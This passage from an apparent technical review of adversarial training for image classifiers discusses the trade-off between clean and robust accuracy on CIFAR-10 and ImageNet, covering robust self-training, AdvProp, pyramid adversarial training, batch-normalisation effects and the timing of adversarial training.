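The extra pictures improved both clean and robust accuracy. Measured against the clean-trained network that also had the extra pictures, the remaining loss of clean accuracy was 4.6 points for PGD training, down from 7.9, and 6.7 points for TRADES, down from 11.2. The 7.9-point figure is uncertain because both accuracies in that row match those of Mądry and colleagues' network and probably come from their paper. If so, part of the improvement for PGD training may come from newer training settings.

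For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than clean training. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and noiseless labels. The remaining drop of several points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 could come from the limited number of extra images, from wrong labels from the first network, or from a real conflict between robustness and clean accuracy.

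The effect on clean accuracy also depends on which changes the network is trained to resist. In the same paper, training against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the picture raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under such changes from 0.2% to 73.9%. With the extra pictures, the two figures rose further, to 95.8% and 75.1%. Rotated and shifted objects occur in ordinary photographs, so learning to recognise them also helps on clean test pictures, whereas carefully chosen changes of 8/255 in every pixel practically never occur by chance.

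Yang and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training made networks smoother around the data but left large generalisation gaps on both clean and attacked images. Adding dropout to TRADES and robust self-training narrowed the gaps and improved both clean and robust test accuracy. At least part of the loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from training choices such as the regulariser, and better choices can recover it.

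By 2024, larger networks and more data had further reduced the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best network from Bartoldson and colleagues, a very large WideResNet trained partly on generated images, reached about 94% clean accuracy and 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best networks trained without adversarial examples were several points higher in clean accuracy, at close to 100%, but the comparison isn't matched because the networks differ in design and training data. According to the trend Bartoldson and colleagues measured, larger networks and datasets would raise robust accuracy only slowly, and it would level off at about 90%.

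### Adversarial examples that improve clean accuracy

Some methods, such as AdvProp (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*), use adversarial examples only to improve accuracy on clean pictures. AdvProp changes how the network handles batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each neuron's output using its mean and spread over the batch. Clean and attacked pictures produce different means and spreads, so normalisation layers shared by both use a compromise that suits neither.

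AdvProp gives adversarial pictures their own normalisation layers and shares all other weights between clean and adversarial pictures. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean pictures. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points. In Kurakin and colleagues' mixed batches, clean and adversarial pictures shared the same normalisation layers, and clean accuracy fell. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the normalisation layers may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

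Later work also found gains with vision transformers. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) altered images at several scales at once, from single pixels to large patches. This raised a medium-sized transformer's clean ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points.

These results show that adversarial examples don't always harm clean accuracy. They don't refute the trade-off, because the methods aren't designed for high accuracy under strong attacks. A network can learn something useful from adversarial images even if it still misclassifies most of them.

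Some of the clean accuracy lost after a switch to adversarial training may come from mismatched normalisation rather than from the weights. If adversarial images fully replace clean ones in training, the network's stored means and variances soon come only from adversarial images, but clean accuracy is measured on clean ones. An experimenter could check this with little computation by recalculating the stored values on clean training images and testing the same network again.

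### What the switch point can change

If the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes from the data, changing when adversarial examples are introduced cannot remove it. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues applies to the final classifier, however it was trained, so a late start could only help a network get closer to the bound.

If robust training lowers clean accuracy because data are limited, the starting weights could affect the result, but a linear example from Raghunathan and colleagues shows that they need not. Suppose training starts from zero weights with the clean example (0, 0, 1) and adds (1, 1, 0) later. The clean phase ends at the weights (0, 0, 1). Gradient descent then raises the first two weights equally until they sum to 1, and stops at (0.5, 0.5, 1). Training on both examples from the start gives the same weights and the same error of 2.75.

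The outcome changes if the clean phase contains information that the later phase lacks. If the clean phase also includes the example (1, 0, 0), with its correct value of 1, it ends at the true weights, (1, 0, 1). These already fit (1, 1, 0), so the second phase doesn't change them and the error stays at zero, even if the extra clean example is then dropped. In this model, the benefit comes from the extra data, not from the order. Networks pretrained on a large dataset have this advantage when they move to a smaller one, and robust self-training provides a similar benefit through labels. Starting adversarial training late on a single dataset doesn't provide it. Real networks aren't linear, so their starting weights can still affect the result in other ways.

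In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10, starting adversarial training from clean-trained weights recovered only 4% to 14% of the clean accuracy lost when it started from random weights. Most other delayed starts changed clean accuracy by three percentage points or less.

A gain of one or two points in clean accuracy is not enough to show that a late start improves the trade-off. In the TRADES experiments of Zhang and colleagues, reducing the weight $1/\lambda$ from 5 to 4 raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, which is too small a change to detect reliably in a single run. A late start that raises clean accuracy by a point and seems to leave robustness unchanged might therefore achieve no more than a small change in $\lambda$ would. Testing this would require training networks at several values of $\lambda$, with and without a clean first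 phase, and checking whether the late start gives higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy.
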